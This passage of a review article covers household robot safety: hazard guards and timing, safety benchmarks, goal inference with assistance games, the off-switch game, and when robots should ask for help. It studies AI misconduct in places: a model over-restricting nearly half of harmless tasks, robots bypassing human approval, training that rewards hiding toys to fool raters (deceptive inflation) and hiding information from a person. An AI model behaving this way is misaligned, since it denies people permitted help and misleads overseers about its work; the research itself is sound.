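The researchers also tested the guard on two hazards chosen from those GPT-5 invented without seeing the existing categories. In one, an object falls when the robot opens a drawer, and in the other, an object is in the path of a door. Across three VLAs, the guard cut harmful trials from 101 out of 120 to 29, while successes in safe layouts fell from 76 out of 120 to 67. The door hazard closely resembles one in the training data, a microwave door that hits something, so the results are better evidence that the guard handles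 new situations than that it handles new kinds of hazard.

The success rates with the guard come only from safe layouts, so they don't show how often a robot in a trap found a safe way to do the job, such as lifting the lamp off first, rather than just stopping.

### When the check has to finish

The guard takes about 0.16 to 0.17 seconds to check an action. Liu and colleagues want the check to finish before any irreversible action, but they also want it to run while the robot moves so that the robot never has to wait. These aims conflict, because a check that runs during a movement can block only the next one. Liu and colleagues argue that this is enough to stop the harm from spreading. That may be true of a spill that grows with each step, but blocking the next movement doesn't help if the current one brings down the lamp.

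A parallel check can still work if the system can interrupt a movement partway through. It then prevents the harm only if

checking time + stopping time < time until the point of no return

Suppose the lamp topples once the book has moved 10 centimetres, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to stop. If the guard's check takes 0.17 seconds, the arm stops after 0.27 seconds. That is soon enough at 0.2 metres per second, because the lamp would topple only after 0.5 seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, the lamp topples after 0.2 seconds, before the arm has stopped.

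Making the robot wait for every check would avoid this problem but add about 51 seconds over 300 decisions. That delay is noticeable in a five-minute task but probably acceptable in a home. However, some movements are hard to pause, such as a step on two legs or a pour that has already begun.

The robot could instead wait only before irreversible actions, but then something has to identify those actions in advance. Taking a book off a desk is normally easy to undo, and only the lamp makes it irreversible here. The robot would therefore have to predict what happens to the lamp before it could decide whether to wait for that prediction. A cruder rule may work better, such as waiting before it moves any object for the first time, or starting every pull slowly.

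Timing may also explain part of the difference between simulated and physical robots, because a simulator can pause while the guard computes, but a real lamp keeps falling. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and real cameras and grippers could also account for the difference.

### Questions about danger

Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-2.0, a set of questions about physical safety, in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the set. Its human labels were checked more carefully than those in ASIMOV-1.0, released earlier that year, and it adds videos and tests of physical limits.

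The stories and videos are based on injury reports from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals, which report around 500,000 injuries a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned a selection of these reports into short scenarios, and other Google models generated the videos and images. Five people labelled each story and each video, and the researchers discarded cases on which the labellers disagreed too much.

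The first part has 319 written scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. The model has to choose the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how the action changes the risk and how severe an injury would be after the action.

The second part has 287 videos of five to ten seconds, 94 of which show a realistic injury. The model must recognise the danger and name the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury.

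The third part pairs 164 images with physical limits. For example, a robot may be able to lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, and the model has to point to the objects this robot can safely lift. If any point lands on a forbidden object, the answer counts as a violation.

Jindal and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since replaced. On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging the effects of actions. The best model was right about an action's effect 74% of the time, and about the severity of injury afterwards 66% of the time. The 74% is well above the 38% that a model would get by always answering that the action made no difference, but it is still low for a robot that has to choose between actions.

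The models also did worse on videos than on text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped less, but it had helped make the videos, which may have given it an advantage. Its estimates of the last moment to intervene were off by 0.75 seconds on average. That is too imprecise for a glass sliding off a table, which lands 0.4 seconds later.

Physical limits were harder still, with violation rates between 38.6% and 75%. Longer reasoning before the answer reduced violations, especially for small models, although more effort did not always reduce them further for the GPT models. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 examples to list every object and mark each as allowed or forbidden before pointing. It broke the limits less often than any other model, with reasoning half as long as before, so an orderly procedure seems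 to have mattered more than the length of the reasoning. But the training examples came from the same process as the test, so the gain may be smaller in a real kitchen.

A model can have a low violation rate without being useful. It never breaks a limit if it points at nothing, or if it points at a single safe object and overlooks ten others. Jindal and colleagues did test their trained model's pointing accuracy separately, and found a small drop that was not statistically significant.

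Google says its newer robotics models are safer. *Gemini Robotics ER-1.6 enhances reasoning to help robots navigate real-world tasks* describes ER 1.6 as the company's safest robotics model up to then. Hansen and Xu report that its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, did better than ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. According to IT Brief UK, Google DeepMind based its claim about ER 2's safety on ASIMOV-2.0. The text of these announcements gives rankings rather than scores, so it doesn't establish how often the newer models still break a limit.

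Hansen and Xu also found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. This tests closed-loop behaviour, in which a robot acts, observes the result and acts again, and which questions about a picture cannot test. In most of ASIMOV-2.0, the model picks from a few answers, and even the pointing task specifies which limit to check. At home, nobody tells a robot which danger to look for, and the robot's own last movement may have created that danger. Google DeepMind has since released ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests, among other things, whether a planner refuses unsafe commands to the robot.

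### Recognising a hazard and handling it

*EmbodiSafety* tests models from late 2026 on 1,092 tasks based on 351 single images, most of which appear with several different instructions. In each task, a model must choose a type of response, such as refusing or going ahead with precautions, then explain the danger and propose a workable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score. It chose the right type of response in 72.6% of tasks, also explained the danger correctly in 69.6%, and got all three parts right in 56.1%. On another 540 tasks, which show a sequence of images, it got everything right in 61.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on the single-image tasks and 57.2% on the sequences.

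In some sequences, the robot may go ahead only if it takes precautions. Even when the models recognised this and correctly explained the danger, GPT-6 Astra failed to propose adequate precautions in 27.1% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 20.2%. For instance, a model might point out that a robot is about to hand someone a knife blade first, but not propose turning the knife round. The standard was lenient, because a model needed to name only half of the expected precautions.

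Claude Opus 5.5 approved none of the harmful requests but put unnecessary restrictions on 49.2% of the harmless single-image tasks. A household robot this cautious would not be much use, and its owner might well switch off the safety checks.

A model can get part of the score from the robot's instructions alone. GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right in 50.3% of the single-image cases with the images and 32.3% without them. The scenes also come from an AI video generator, so they may lack the clutter and poor lighting of a real home, and no robot acts on the model's answers.

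### Skill without caution

A robot may fail to put a phone on a hot stove because it dropped the phone, not because it was being cautious. To help distinguish the two, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that takes the same movements. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray and the dangerous task is to put it on a stove. The study also records whether the robot reaches "commitment", the stage just before the harm becomes irreversible, even if it doesn't then complete the task.

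Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models (VLAs) only on safe demonstrations. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the dangerous ones. In simulation, π₀ completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, and reached commitment in 61% of the dangerous ones. Counting only completed harm would have missed nearly half of the cases that reached commitment.

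The same happened on a real robot arm, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards and a soft mannequin for the baby. π₀ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It handed the mannequin a dangerous object in 82% of trials.

In these tests, unlike in most of the EnvTrap layouts, the instruction itself is dangerous, so the model doesn't have to work out a chain of events. Chen and colleagues had a VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, judge whether the tasks were dangerous. It recognised all of the electrical, fire and privacy hazards, but none of the cases in which the robot would damage or throw away someone's belongings. It also wrongly flagged 33% of the safe tasks in the fire category.

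Chen and colleagues suggest that VLAs inherit some knowledge of hazards from the VLMs they are built on, but that training on movements suppresses it or leaves it unused. The judge's results support this only indirectly, because the judge was a separate model and the VLAs may never have had the same knowledge.

Training on refusals can greatly reduce harm. Chen and colleagues added an equal number of examples in which the arm approaches a dangerous task and then returns to its home position. On the real arm, the rate of completed harm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same. In simulation, π₀ still completed 4% of the dangerous tasks, mostly in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions look and sound alike. The model had therefore probably learned to recognise certain objects and phrases more than danger in general.

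*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) reports a similar improvement in scenes where movement could injure someone. Safety training cut one model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%. Eight other models, without this training, had rates between 95.67% and 100%. Almost any movement in such a scene counts as unsafe, apparently even movement away from the person, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. This makes the figures less alarming than they look.

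Large general models can also control robot arms directly. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six such models on four unsafe instructions and reports that Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. These models are also becoming more skilful. On four ordinary tasks, such as stacking bowls, Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model can tell from the wording alone that an order to mutilate a doll is suspicious, but it can't tell from an order to clear the desk that a lamp is standing on the books.

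## How a robot infers what a person wants, and how it gets it wrong

Even a robot that could predict every consequence of its movements would have to know which ones people want. A person may want an egg broken but not a vase. Many researchers therefore treat the person's goal as a hidden variable. The goal determines which action is right, but the robot can only infer it from the person's words, gestures and behaviour.

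### The goal as a hidden variable

The standard model of acting with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has states s, actions a, probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that an action leads to a new state, probabilities O(o | s′, a) that the robot then observes o, and a reward for each step. The robot can't see the state, so it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

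b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum predicts which state the action led to, and the factor O gives more weight to states that fit the observation. The sign ∝ means that the robot rescales the results to add up to 1.

In an ordinary POMDP, the designer still has to write down the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hide part of it from the robot as well. In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and both receive

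R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the robot's, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, and the robot starts with only a prior probability for each possible value. Because the robot earns the person's reward, a robot that learns its owner likes coffee in the morning has a reason to bring coffee, not to want coffee itself.

Games in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this one reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Each hidden state of the POMDP pairs a state s with a possible goal θ, so a kitchen with 1,000 states and 20 possible goals gives 20,000 pairs. The robot doesn't need to remember everything the person has done, because the current state and its belief about θ are enough to act optimally. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative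 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later found a much faster way to solve this kind of cooperative game.

To learn about θ from behaviour, the robot needs a model of how people choose. A common one is noisy rationality:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a; θ)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′; θ)/τ)

Here Q is how well action a serves goal θ, and τ is the amount of noise. With τ close to 0, the person always picks the best action, and with a very large τ, they choose at random. In between, people make cheap mistakes often and expensive ones rarely. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's new belief, called the posterior:

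P(θ | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, θ) · P(θ)

### Two cups

Suppose a person points towards two cups that stand side by side and tells the robot, "Wash that one and throw the other away." Before the gesture, the robot gives each cup a probability of 0.5 of being the one to wash. Someone who wanted the left cup washed would point this way with probability 0.8. Someone who wanted the right cup washed would do so with probability 0.4, because the cups nearly touch and people point carelessly. (The two numbers don't have to add up to 1, because they describe people with different goals.) The posterior is

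P(left | gesture) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

A robot that acts on its best guess will therefore throw away the wrong cup one time in three. Whether being right two thirds of the time is good enough depends on the cups, and a developer can set a confidence level below which the robot asks the person. The robot can also wash the left cup first and put off throwing anything away, since washing the wrong cup does no harm.

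If the person points again, independently of the first time, the odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. But a person who keeps pointing from the same chair at the same angle adds almost no information. If the robot wrongly treated each video frame as a new gesture, the odds would reach 1,024:1 after ten frames, which is a third of a second at 30 frames a second.

Some teams train robots to work out which object a person means. *DeicticVLA* (2026) combines spoken instructions with pointing, and one of its tasks is to put a block into a particular bowl out of two to five identical ones.

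### Orders that leave things out

People giving instructions expect the listener to infer a lot. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. As the tasks went from one object movement to three or more, the average instruction lengthened only from 9.1 to 15.8 words. The share of necessary facts (what to do, with which object, and where to put it) that people mentioned in any form fell from 95% to 74%. The share they stated outright, leaving nothing to infer from the scene, fell from 89% to 27%.

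Xu and Wu then tested three robot-control models on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts for each wording. The best model, π0.5, succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. Stating only the desired result ("The banana should be in the bowl") lowered this to 33.5%, and stating only the intent ("I want to clear the table") lowered it to 22.8%. Descriptions that the model could resolve by looking, such as "the bin on the left", lowered success by less than three percentage points. The model was therefore fairly good at finding things but much worse at working out what the person wanted.

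These figures don't show how often a misunderstanding does damage, because a robot that does nothing also fails the task. Language isn't the only problem either, since π0.5 failed at 62% of the tasks with complete instructions. On tasks with several steps, all three models did better when given one step at a time, and better still when the arm returned to its home position between steps.

Rewording a request can make a model interpret it as the opposite. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested the language models inside robot-control systems on ten spatial requests, each phrased in two ways. One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, understood all ten in one phrasing. When the sentence named the reference object first, as in "to the left of the plate, put the glass", it understood only four and reversed the relation in the other six. If the plate were near the right edge of a table, putting the glass to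 its right instead of its left could drop the glass on the floor.

A robot can succeed without understanding its instruction. If it faces one dirty cup and a sink, it may wash the cup whatever its owner tells it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tests for this by keeping the scene the same and changing the object named in the instruction. It confirms earlier findings that models often fail when the instruction changes this way. In *Sight* (2026), a physical robot running the model π0.5 faced several possible targets, and it picked and handled the right one in 47% of trials. An addition to the model, also called Sight, raised this to 76%.

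### What the robot's cameras miss

Sometimes an instruction makes sense only from where the person is standing. Someone at a kitchen counter might look into an open cupboard and ask for "that one", while the robot sees only the back of the cupboard door.

In *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 people asking a two-armed mobile robot, in their own words, for help with household tasks. Participants wore glasses that filmed their view and tracked their gaze, and a human operator who could see the whole scene steered the robot. The recordings contain 1,836 requests over about 39 hours. The researchers then gave a vision-language model (VLM), Gemma-4-31B, different parts of the recordings and measured how often it identified the right locations.

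| Information given to the model | Locations identified correctly |
|---|---|
| The person's words | 20.5% |
| Words and the robot's cameras | 54.9% |
| Words, the robot's cameras and the person's view | 71.1% |
| All of these and the person's gaze | 77.7% |

The model was the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from the extra information. Marking the centre of the person's view instead of their true gaze gave only 71.4%, so knowing exactly where someone is looking helps. However, this requires a wearable camera, which most people won't want to wear at home.

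Zhang and colleagues also built a complete system and let it carry out 27 requests on the physical robot without help. It completed five, or 18.5%. Poor understanding explains only part of the failures, because the robot also made movement errors. In separate tests, it completed 68% of pick-and-place attempts and 81% of navigation steps. Requests take about 3.5 steps on average, so if half the steps are of each kind and they fail independently, movement errors alone would reduce success to about 36%. With only 27 requests, chance may explain much of the gap between 36% and 18.5%.

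### Misreading people

A robot can see everything relevant and still draw the wrong conclusion because its model of people is wrong. For example, a person with a hand tremor might point to the left cup 80% of the time when they want it and 40% of the time when they want the right one. A robot that expects steady hands might assume 95% and 5% instead. If the person is equally likely to want either cup and points to the left one, the robot would be 95% sure they want it but would be wrong a third of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the usual noise model as typically unrealistic.

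People also behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that started out regarding all preferences as equally likely would conclude from this that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching the robot this way gets her a better result, but only if the robot interprets her choice as teaching. Similarly, someone who chops a carrot very slowly for a robot to copy probably doesn't want the robot to always chop slowly.

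A person's goal can also change partway through a task. Someone starts making pasta, finds there is none left, and switches to toast. Suppose each action is twice as likely under the person's true goal as under the other. After ten actions that fit pasta, a robot that assumes goals never change puts the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of pasta, and it needs ten actions that fit toast to return to even odds. If the robot instead allows a 5% chance of a change before every action, its confidence in pasta levels off at about 95%, and toast becomes the likelier goal after three actions. However, this robot always remains slightly uncertain, even about people who never change their minds.

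A person's new goal may not be on the robot's list of possible goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new goals as the scene changes. For instance, once a person has steered a robot arm to open an oven, a sensible guess is that they want to put food in. *Gaze2Act* (2026) uses the person's gaze to redirect a humanoid during a task.

Several people in one home may want different things. A grandfather keeps his pills on the kitchen counter so he can reach them, and his daughter moves them to a high shelf so her toddler can't. A robot that assumes a single θ treats this as one person being inconsistent. After 50 observations of each, it still can't tell where the pills belong, and 50 more won't help. A locked box on the counter might satisfy both people, but neither has shown the robot that solution. Somebody also has to decide whose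 wishes count, which the robot can't settle by inference alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave groups with competing aims to future work.

Movements are ambiguous too, especially at the start. The first 20 centimetres of a reach towards a shelf look the same whether the person wants the salt or the jar beside it. If the robot guesses salt and reaches for the jar to help, but the person was reaching for the jar, its arm and the person's hand may collide. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that acts so that the person's next step reveals more about their goal. In a shared cooking task where recipes had many steps in common, this method identified the person's goal earlier than two others.

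Predictions can also arrive too late. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that predicts which object a person steering a robot arm intends to grasp. On recordings of 20 steps from tasks such as making tea, the system always had the right object among its candidates and took 3.7 seconds on average to make a confident prediction. That is fast enough for this purpose, because the first grasp came almost 50 seconds later. But a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than five metres in 3.7 seconds. To avoid collisions, robots therefore also need to keep a protective distance from people that doesn't depend on predicting where they are going.

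### Letting a person decide

As well as lacking information that the person has, the robot may have information that the person lacks. This affects whether the robot should let the person overrule it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. A rational person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting therefore gains

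E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which is never negative. It is greater than zero whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

In the two-cup example, suppose that throwing away the right-hand cup is worth +3 if the robot has understood the person correctly and −3 if it hasn't. If the robot has a two-thirds chance of being right, acting at once is worth 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2, because the person lets the robot throw the cup away if it is unwanted and stops the robot if it isn't. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working, even though it is probably right.

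If the person decides correctly only with probability q, waiting is worth 3q − 1, which exceeds 1 only when q is above two thirds. Since right and wrong decisions carry equal stakes here, the robot should wait exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the robot. A robot that is 99% sure should wait only for someone who is right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. This reasoning is dangerous when the robot is wrongly certain, as with the person with a tremor. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirm for several models of imperfect human choice that an AI system will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

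The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. Their smallest example is about software. A person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

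| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. The average payoff from running it is −1 with version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 with version 2.0, so she agrees. Over all four cases, this policy averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best policy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half of the time, although both want the same thing.

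The two do even better if the assistant can tell her which code it has, because she can then avoid both bad combinations. The average becomes (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when an AI system can report everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always waiting. This doesn't hold when communication is only partial. In some games, adding a single possible message changes the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the person more information about her own side can also make the assistant wait less.

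The same thing can happen with a robot. Its wrist camera may show it the label of a cleaning product, while only the owner knows that the floor is unsealed wood. If the robot can only beep for permission, the owner has to guess what is in the bottle. If it names the product first, she can decide whether to use it on that floor.

Garber and colleagues assume that asking has no downside, that there is only one decision and that the person is rational. Their examples show that a shared goal isn't always enough to make a robot defer to people, but they don't establish how common such situations are.

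### Rewards for looking successful

Developers can train a robot on human ratings, often by showing people recordings of two attempts and asking which is better. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine what happens when the raters see only part of the scene. Training then favours a high value of

G_obs = the average true value of an attempt, according to what the rater believes after seeing the recording

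Suppose a robot has to tidy away toys and a person rates its attempts. Toys in the box are worth 5 points, toys left on the floor 0, and toys pushed under the sofa −1. The rater can see the floor but not into the box or under the sofa. When the floor is clear, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the toys are in the box and a 20% chance that they are under the sofa, so she values the attempt at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8.

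When the robot tries to put the toys in the box, it succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise leaves them on the floor. The true value of trying averages 3.5, but a success is rated 3.8 and a failure 0, so the ratings average 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66. Pushing the toys under the sofa always works and is rated 3.8, although its true value is −1. Training therefore teaches the robot to push the toys under the sofa. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which doesn't require the robot to intend to deceive.

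Now suppose the robot improves and always gets the toys into the box. This is worth 5, but the rating is still 3.8. If the robot interrupts the rater to show her the full box, the nuisance lowers the true value to 4, but the rating rises to 4, so training reinforces the interruption. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, any policy that has the highest rating but not the highest true value shows at least one of these two faults when compared with a truly best policy that has a lower rating.

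The paper's examples involve installing software, but it cites an earlier case in which human evaluators misjudged the movement of a simulated robot hand. From one camera angle, it can be hard to tell whether a hand is gripping an object or just in front of it. Since most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn by imitation, this problem arises mainly when developers add training on human ratings.

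Lang and colleagues tested a correction that accounts for what the rater believes about the parts she can't see. In four small test cases, ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of these to luck. The correction needs an accurate description of the rater's beliefs, which is hard to obtain, so adding a second camera under the sofa may be easier.

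Even a robot that shares a person's aims can have reason to limit what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves this for several situations. For example, if a tired person is more likely to choose badly from a long list of options, the robot may do better by hiding some of them. It may also hide information so that her choice reveals what she prefers, but it has no reason to do this if she can tell it her preferences directly.

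### Robots that don't calculate probabilities

One objection to this theory is that it describes few real robots, because they rarely compute posteriors over goals. A VLA's usual training doesn't require it to track the different things a person might have meant. A home also has far too many possible goals to list, and even the simplified assistance game is hard to solve.

One reply is that the theory is useful for judging a robot however it works inside. A robot that picks up the left cup has taken a one-in-three risk, whether or not it calculated that risk. If a robot reports probabilities, its developers can test them without knowing how the robot produced them. If it reports a probability of two thirds for each of 300 gestures, it should be right about 200 times.

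Some robots calculate posterior probabilities of a person's possible goals, mainly where the person and the robot share control of an arm. The system built by Fu and colleagues gives each proposed goal a weight and updates the weights with Bayes' rule each time the person moves the joystick. Goals that fit the movement gain weight, and the robot helps with the most likely one. If no goal fits, the robot returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time steering with this system than with other methods and were more satisfied with it.

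Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, combine Bayes' rule with an existing VLA:

p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) · p(a)

The VLA supplies p(a), the probability of each movement before the person intervenes, and the joystick command u is the evidence used to update it. If the VLA favours moving 10 centimetres to the right, the person steers towards 4 centimetres, and both are equally uncertain, the arm moves about 7 centimetres. The system updates about 15 times a second without retraining the VLA, so speed isn't a decisive obstacle. But the resulting posterior is over movements, not goals, so it can help the arm grip a cup properly without showing whether the person wants the cup washed or thrown away.

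Both systems also rely on a person using a joystick, who supplies new evidence many times a second and can correct a wrong guess before it matters. A household robot that receives one sentence and then works alone for ten minutes has much less evidence of what the person wants.

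## When a robot should ask before acting

A household robot given an unclear instruction can act on its best guess, wait until it knows more, or ask. Asking often gets the most information, but it takes up someone's time, and a robot that asks about everything saves its owner little work.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that the robot's best guess is wrong with probability p, that a mistake costs L and that a question costs c. Acting on the guess then costs p · L on average. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs c and nothing more, so the robot should ask when

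p · L > c

In the two-cup example, the robot had a one-in-three chance of throwing away the wrong cup. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for asking a question. If both cups are chipped mugs and a mistake loses 1 point, acting loses a third of a point on average, so the robot should act. If one cup is an heirloom and a mistake loses 50 points, acting loses about 16.7 points on average, so the robot should ask. Acting and asking are equally good when a mistake loses 6 points.

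How sure the robot must be before acting depends on the task. It is right to act on the mugs when it is only 67% sure, but it should ask about the heirloom even when it is 95% sure, because 0.05 × 50 is still more than 2.

A robot may still be wrong after hearing the answer. If the probability of this is e, it should ask when (p − e) · L > c. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot arm has failed at a task and can either try a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The penalty is 1 for the right repair and 3 for a question, and a wrong repair adds 10. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. Here the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. If the penalty for a question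 is only 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models (VLMs) and found that none properly adjusted how often it asked questions to the stated penalty for asking. As the penalty rose from 1 to 10, three models kept asking every time, while another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence didn't help determine when to ask either. One reported 50% on every failed grasp, and another reported 100% even when its answer was that nobody could determine the cause. Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties. They tested fairly small models, and larger ones may instead ask too little. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification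 too rarely to show whether they did so at the right moments.

Sometimes the robot can find the answer in its own sensors, which is far less disruptive than asking someone. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple classifier identified the cause from force readings 98.6% of the time, but no classifier using camera images did better than about 55%. When given the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six VLMs also diagnosed these failures better than a baseline that always guesses the most common cause.

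### What waiting adds

If an action is irreversible, waiting can be better even when acting has a positive expected value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 economics paper by Arrow and Fisher, considers the development of natural land when nobody yet knows how much preserving it is worth. Because development is permanent and preserved land can still be developed later, the prospect of learning more gives preservation an extra value, which a calculation based only on today's averages leaves out. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

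Suppose a robot clearing out a fridge finds an unlabelled jar. The jar is 95% likely to be rubbish, in which case throwing it away is worth 1 point. It is 5% likely to hold a sourdough starter the owner has kept for years, and throwing that away loses 10 points. Throwing the jar away now is therefore worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is better than keeping it forever. But the owner will be home this evening and will know what it is. If keeping the jar until then loses 0.1 points because it takes up space, waiting to ask is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

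The information is worth 0.5 points here, and waiting beats acting by 0.4 points once the lost space is counted. The first figure is the quasi-option value, and the second corresponds to the measure of option value that Dixit and Pindyck made popular in the study of investment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures relate.

The argument for waiting applies only when the robot is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and the robot could learn more before acting. If nobody will ever identify the jar, keeping it only takes up space. If the robot can put the jar in a box by the door instead of emptying it, the action is reversible and the robot can get on with the job. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as when a toddler has a pill in his mouth. Asking takes time, and the robot may no longer be able to recover when the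 answer arrives.

A robot that learns on the job also has to decide how long to keep asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that when some mistakes are irreparable, any learning method will in general either ask a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, the rate of questions can fall towards zero while the learner does almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar approach, in which the learner acts in situations close to those it has already asked about and asks in unfamiliar ones.

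### KnowNo: asking when more than one option is left

The rule p · L > c needs a trustworthy p, which language models often fail to supply. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, get round this with a method called KnowNo. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

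1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the order, then proposes four different next steps, A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score. (Scoring whole sentences would penalise long ones.)
3. Before the robot goes into use, people label the right option in N example situations, called the calibration set. For each one, the program records 1 minus the right option's score.
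4. The program sorts these N numbers and takes the k-th smallest, q. Here k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and ε is the error rate the user will accept.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The guarantee is

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds because a new situation from the same source as the calibration set is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls among the k lowest is therefore at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. The model's scores don't have to be accurate for this to hold, but a bad model leaves more options under consideration, so the robot asks more often.

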